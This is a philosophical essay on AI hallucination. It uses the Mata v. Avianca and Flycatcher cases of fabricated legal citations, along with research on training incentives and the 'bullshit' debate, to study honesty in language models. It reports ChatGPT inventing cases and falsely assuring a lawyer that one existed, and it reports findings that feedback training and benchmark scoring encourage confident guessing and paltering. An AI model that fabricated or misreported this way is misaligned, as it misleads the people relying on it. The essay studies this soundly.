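In March 2023, lawyers in a New York federal court cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a nonexistent case that ChatGPT had made up without being asked to. GPT-4, by contrast, made up the name "Marion Starlight" at a user's request.

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who wrote the brief, was working for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca argued that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Schwartz wanted to show that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of super search engine.

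Castel (2023), the judge in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, described what happened next. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT for an argument, and it gave him one without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up". The citation for *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which refers to a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, beginning on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. An unrelated decision by another court occupies that part of the volume.

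Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, so Castel ordered copies, and Schwartz's colleague filed extracts that ChatGPT had generated. *Varghese* opens with Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was in the main legal databases. He later told the court that this answer had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was responding "without regard for the truth". Castel did not believe all of Schwartz's accounts. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge to whom the six fake opinions were attributed.

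The publicity did not stop the practice. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) cites a database that had recorded 1,870 cases of AI hallucination worldwide by 11 August 2026. In one of them, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a toy company sued several sellers over trademarks, and one seller's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Asked to explain himself, he contrasted his conduct with Schwartz's and attributed to *Mata* a sentence that does not appear in it. Judge Failla traced the sentence to an article on a law firm's website. Feldman's next brief cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, with references that led to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet shops.

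Failla concluded that AI had produced the false citations and that Feldman had failed to check them. On 5 February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), in October she awarded $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors.

The two judges had to decide what the lawyers had done wrong, which is a separate question from what went wrong in the software. People call an invented citation a misrepresentation, a malfunction or bullshit, and each term applies under different conditions.

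### What an invented citation misrepresents

Only something with a truth condition can misrepresent. If a chatbot's words belong to English, its citation has a truth condition, but an invented case raises a difficulty that the Alexandre Dumas example did not, because "Varghese" refers to nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are false. Bertrand Russell held that "The present king of France is bald" is false, because part of its content is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that someone who says it makes neither a true nor a false statement, because there is nobody for the statement to be about. So "*Varghese* held that a bankruptcy stops the clock" is false on Russell's account and neither true nor false on Strawson's.

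The citation is false on both accounts. Someone who cites a case also claims that it appears on a certain page of a certain volume. The volume and the page exist, and anyone who looks there will find a different decision. Feldman's quotation from *Mata* is simpler still, because *Mata* is a real decision and the quoted words do not appear in it.

Whether the citation counts as a claim depends on the request. If Schwartz had asked for a fictional precedent for a training exercise, the same citation would not have misrepresented anything, just as a novelist does not misrepresent Dumas by making him curse the rain. But he asked for "specific holdings in federal cases", and by ordinary conventions a reply to that is a report about real courts.

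The sentence is false, but ChatGPT's inner states need not have been. Those that produced "925 F.3d 1339" may have carried only the correct information that a volume number, a series and a page number come next in a legal citation.

Josefa Toribio distinguishes misrepresentation from malfunction and divides misrepresentation into two kinds. "Mindless misrepresentation" occurs when a system that is working properly misrepresents something but cannot be held responsible for it. "Cognitive error" is misrepresentation in a fuller sense. The false citation fits the mindless kind if ChatGPT was working properly.

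### A good predictor that states falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong argument that a language model can do its job of predicting the next word as well as its evidence allows and still produce false sentences. To introduce the argument, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

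Suppose that a document reads "She was born on", followed by a date, and that nothing in the model's training gave any information about this woman. The best the model can do is to spread its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Its prediction error is then

−ln(1/365) = 5.9

A more cautious model might put 90% of its probability on "a date I do not know" and spread the other 10% over the dates. Since the document does give a date, its error would be

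−ln(0.1/365) = 8.2

Training would therefore push the cautious model towards the even spread. Nothing is false yet, since a probability of 1/365 for each date is a sensible forecast. But a program then draws one continuation from these probabilities and prints it as a plain statement, without the probabilities, and that statement is false 364 times out of 365. A weather forecaster would make false statements in much the same way if she announced "It will rain" whenever a spinner landed on the 30% of the dial marked "rain", however good her forecasts were.

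How often this happens depends on how many facts the training texts mention only rarely. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate this. In a sample from a large collection, the fraction of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item drawn will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training texts appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further texts of the same kind will be new to the model. A model that states birthdays as often as the texts do will have to guess at those, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

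They also prove a more general result, which links producing false statements to failing to recognise them. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half false ones, and sort it by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Simplifying their notation, the result is

h ≥ 2m − r − δ

Here h is the share of the model's output that is false, and m is the share of the mixture that this method sorts wrongly. The ratio r is the number of acceptable answers to a question divided by the number of false ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often real texts contain them. For birthdays, there are two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so r is about 0.005. If the method sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly and δ is 0.01, then at least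 18.5% of what the model produces is false. Sorting errors are linked to false output because a false statement passes the test only when the model gives it a fairly high probability, and the model is apt to produce such statements.

The proof assumes that every training text is true, so the errors it predicts do not come from bad data. Real texts also contain mistakes, such as the common one about Reno, and a model that predicts those texts well will repeat the mistakes.

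Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had pretraining and no further training. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never be wrong, but it would predict text very poorly. A model that matched the true distribution of texts exactly would also state no falsehoods if the texts contained none, but it would need an impossibly large amount of data.

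Legal citations are arbitrary in the way birthdays are. Nothing about an overbooked flight determines that the decision will begin on page 1339, and most decisions are discussed far less than a famous person's birthday. Schwartz's request was even harder to answer correctly, because he wanted cases for a proposition that perhaps no court had ever accepted. If none had, the most typical continuation of his request, a case name with a volume and page number, had to be false.

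### A machine without coffee

A device malfunctions when it fails to perform its function because it is defective. In Roloff's example, a working coffee machine that is empty fails to make coffee but does not malfunction. ChatGPT seems to have been in a similar position in early 2023. It had no law library to consult, and if the case Schwartz wanted did not exist, its training texts could not have contained it.

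One could test the comparison by giving the chatbot a good database to search. If it then cites cases correctly, its earlier failures came from its circumstances. If it retrieves the right page and still prints the wrong number, something in the chatbot is at fault.

Even then, calling a device defective requires a standard for how it ought to be. The cabinetmaker's clamp was defective because the blacksmith's work departed from her drawing. If he had followed a bad drawing, we would blame the design, and every clamp made from it would slip in the same way. No drawing specifies a language model's weights. ChatGPT's weights were presumably as training had left them, and any exact copy would have been as likely to invent *Varghese*. A storage fault that scrambled some of the weights would be closer to the clamp's crooked jaw, but the model might then print gibberish rather than a plausible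 court case.

An empty coffee machine produces hot water, which nobody mistakes for coffee, whereas ChatGPT produced something that looked like a court case. Better coffee machines have a light that comes on when the coffee runs out. If the light fails, it has malfunctioned, even though the rest of the machine works. So it matters whether a chatbot has any part whose function, like the light's, is to signal that something is missing.

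*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes something of this sort in Anthropic's model Claude. Certain internal states make Claude decline to answer, and they are active by default. Other states, associated with well-known names such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress them, so Claude answers. The researchers made up the name Michael Batkin and asked Claude which sport he plays. Claude declined to answer, but when they artificially activated the states associated with known answers, it replied that he plays chess. They suggest that ordinary hallucinations can arise in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has no other information about the person.

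Like the edits to Othello-GPT, this is better evidence than a correlation would be. But it concerns one model, and ChatGPT's false citations came from a different model two years earlier. It also doesn't settle what the suppressing state means. If the state means *there are facts to report here*, it is false when it lets through an answer about an unknown person with a familiar name. If it means only *this name is familiar*, it is true, and the fault lies in using it to let answers through.

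The philosopher Karen Neander would favour the modest description. In "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995), she considers antelopes whose altered haemoglobin raised the blood's uptake of oxygen, which let them live on higher ground and leave more descendants. These effects all help explain why the trait spread. But if an antelope starves on the high ground in a bad winter, its haemoglobin has not malfunctioned. Neander argues that we should judge a part by the most immediate thing it is supposed to do, which for haemoglobin is to take up oxygen. By that rule, a frog's detector is for responding to small dark moving things, and only a faulty detector could misrepresent a pellet.

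Neander's rule is sensible about malfunction. We should not call a network broken because a lawyer failed to check its output, or because the case he wanted did not exist. The rule is less attractive for error, since it counts nearly every false alarm in a healthy animal as correct. Millikan separates error from malfunction, so a healthy frog can be wrong about a pellet, just as a healthy ear can fail in a vacuum. Words, at least, can be false without a malfunction, because *Varghese* is a false citation whether or not anything was wrong with ChatGPT. Whether Neander or Millikan is right about the model's inner states remains open, and we cannot settle it from the model's answers alone.

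### Whether ChatGPT bullshits

Schwartz's phrase about ChatGPT, "without regard for the truth", is close to an earlier definition of bullshit by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt contrasts the bullshitter with the liar. A lie misrepresents the facts, or what the speaker believes about them. Bullshit need not be false, but by its nature it misrepresents the speaker's "enterprise", or what he is up to. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, and he doesn't care whether what he tells them is true.

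In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the concept of bullshit to chatbots. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a failed attempt to perceive, and they think the metaphor matters because such descriptions guide policymakers and the public. They also deny that ChatGPT lies. Its makers designed it to produce text that looks capable of being true or false, and the program cannot be concerned with whether the text is true.

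Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is produced with indifference to its truth but without the intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit adds that intention. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions, and they suggest that its function of imitating human speech might be enough to give it one.

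Sarah Fisher took a more qualified view in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, published in the same journal later that year. She agrees that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that with suitable guardrails it need not, so how much a model bullshits depends on how it is made. It seems better to ask how much a given model bullshits than whether language models as a class are bullshitters. Even a chatbot that cares about nothing has assessed its answers in Fisher's sense if it looks up each citation and removes the ones it can't find.

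The dispute depends on what "indifference" means. In one sense, to be indifferent is simply to lack concern. A thermometer is indifferent to the truth in this sense, but nobody thinks thermometers bullshit. In a second sense, only someone who could have cared, like the orator, can be indifferent. If Frankfurt meant the second sense, bullshit requires a mind, and saying that ChatGPT bullshits is either a figure of speech or a large claim, that ChatGPT has a mind.

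A third sense of indifference requires no mind. A source of statements is indifferent to the truth about some matter if it would have made the same statements had the truth been different. A stuck thermometer is indifferent to the temperature in this sense, but a working one is not, because its reading would change with the temperature. This is probably the most useful sense for machines, and it allows a model to be indifferent about one thing and not about another. ChatGPT gives Einstein's birthday correctly, and if he had been born a day later, the encyclopedias would have had the later date and so, in all likelihood, would ChatGPT. But it would have given page 1339 for the invented case whatever any court had done.

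Hicks and colleagues could accept this and still call all of ChatGPT's output bullshit, because even its true answers come from the same process. That goes too far. The process is the same, but in Einstein's case the fact shaped the texts that shaped the answer.

A stuck thermometer is indifferent in the third sense, but it does not bullshit, because bullshit also has to pass for something else. For hard bullshit, Hicks and colleagues look for an intention to deceive, but deception doesn't always need one. A viceroy butterfly's wings are for fooling birds, though the butterfly intends nothing. A chatbot's confident tone would likewise be for misleading people about what it is doing if training had kept the tone *because* it led people to think that something had checked the facts. Imitating human speech is not enough to give the tone this function, since actors and ventriloquists imitate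 speech without deceiving anyone, and most of the text that a pretrained model learns to imitate is sincere. Training on human ratings is a more likely source, since raters may reward an answer for sounding as if someone had looked it up.

### What the later training rewards

Pretraining explains why a base model states falsehoods, but chatbots go through further training, partly to stop them from doing so. Kalai and colleagues report that several studies found that training on human or AI feedback reduces hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They attribute the remaining falsehoods to the way the field scores its models.

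Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points if it answers and none if it replies "I don't know", so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way, while the tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance.

They propose that the instructions should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the model that guesses with a 30% chance of being right can expect

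0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points

It does better to admit that it doesn't know. An answer becomes worth giving only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

The argument about scoring is simple arithmetic and is correct. It is less certain how much the argument explains, because a benchmark changes a model only if developers train on similar tests or use the scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much developers do this. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and they shift some of the responsibility from the companies that train the models to the tests that everyone uses.

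A model that guesses for this reason is also not a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because under right-or-wrong scoring the best guess is the answer most likely to be true. A student who fills in every box on a multiple-choice exam pays close attention to which answer is right but ignores whether she knows enough to answer. If this were the whole explanation, "bluffing" would be the fairer word.

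Training on human ratings may make models bullshit more. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index", which measures how loosely a model's claims follow its own estimate of whether they are true. The study also counts four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. The tests included 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback made the bullshit significantly worse. Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular.

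This is compatible with the finding that feedback reduces hallucinations, because stating falsehoods is different from being indifferent to the truth. A model might drop its conspiracy theories because raters recognise and dislike them, but also stop adjusting its claims to how likely they are because raters like confidence. It would then state fewer falsehoods and be more indifferent to the truth, which Frankfurt's definition allows. An older result about GPT-4 fits this explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave its answers matched how often they were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

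The index assumes that a model has its own estimate to compare with its claims. This estimate need not be a belief in any rich sense. Research cited by Kalai and colleagues, such as a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and others, found signals in a model's activations that predict whether its answer is accurate. So a model may state a falsehood while it has an inner state of a kind that usually accompanies falsehoods.

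A model that gives a false answer despite an internal signal that the answer is inaccurate is not necessarily lying. As with the probes of Othello-GPT, a signal that researchers can read may play no part in what the model does. If training never connected the accuracy signal to the choice between answering and declining, the signal has no effect on that choice, just as the jay's state had no effect on its behaviour before it had tasted a monarch, and a model that answers in spite of the signal has not ignored a warning. If training did connect them, as the experiments on Claude suggest it can, then the signal has the function of holding back answers like *Varghese*, and a false answer that it fails to hold back is a failure by the model's own standard. Scoring that always rewards a guess would tend to weaken the connection, while looking up each citation and penalising the missing ones would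 strengthen it.

Whether and how ChatGPT failed when it cited *Varghese* therefore depends on which of its possible functions one has in mind. The citation is false in every row of the table.

| If the model's function is to | Did it perform the function? | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | Yes, perhaps as well as anything could | Neither malfunction nor error, because a citation was the likely continuation |
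| Match example answers | Yes, if the examples always supplied a case, and no, if some of them admitted that there was none | At most a failure to extend the examples to a new request |
| Please human raters | Yes, if the raters did not look the case up | Soft bullshit, and the hard kind if training favoured answers because they seemed to rest on research |
| Pass right-or-wrong tests | No, but declining would have scored no better | A bluff |
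| Pass a check that looks up citations | No | An error by the standard of its own training, and a malfunction only if some part is defective |
| Give true and useful answers, as its developers want | No | Unfavourable conditions if it had no access to the cases, and poor design if it should have declined |
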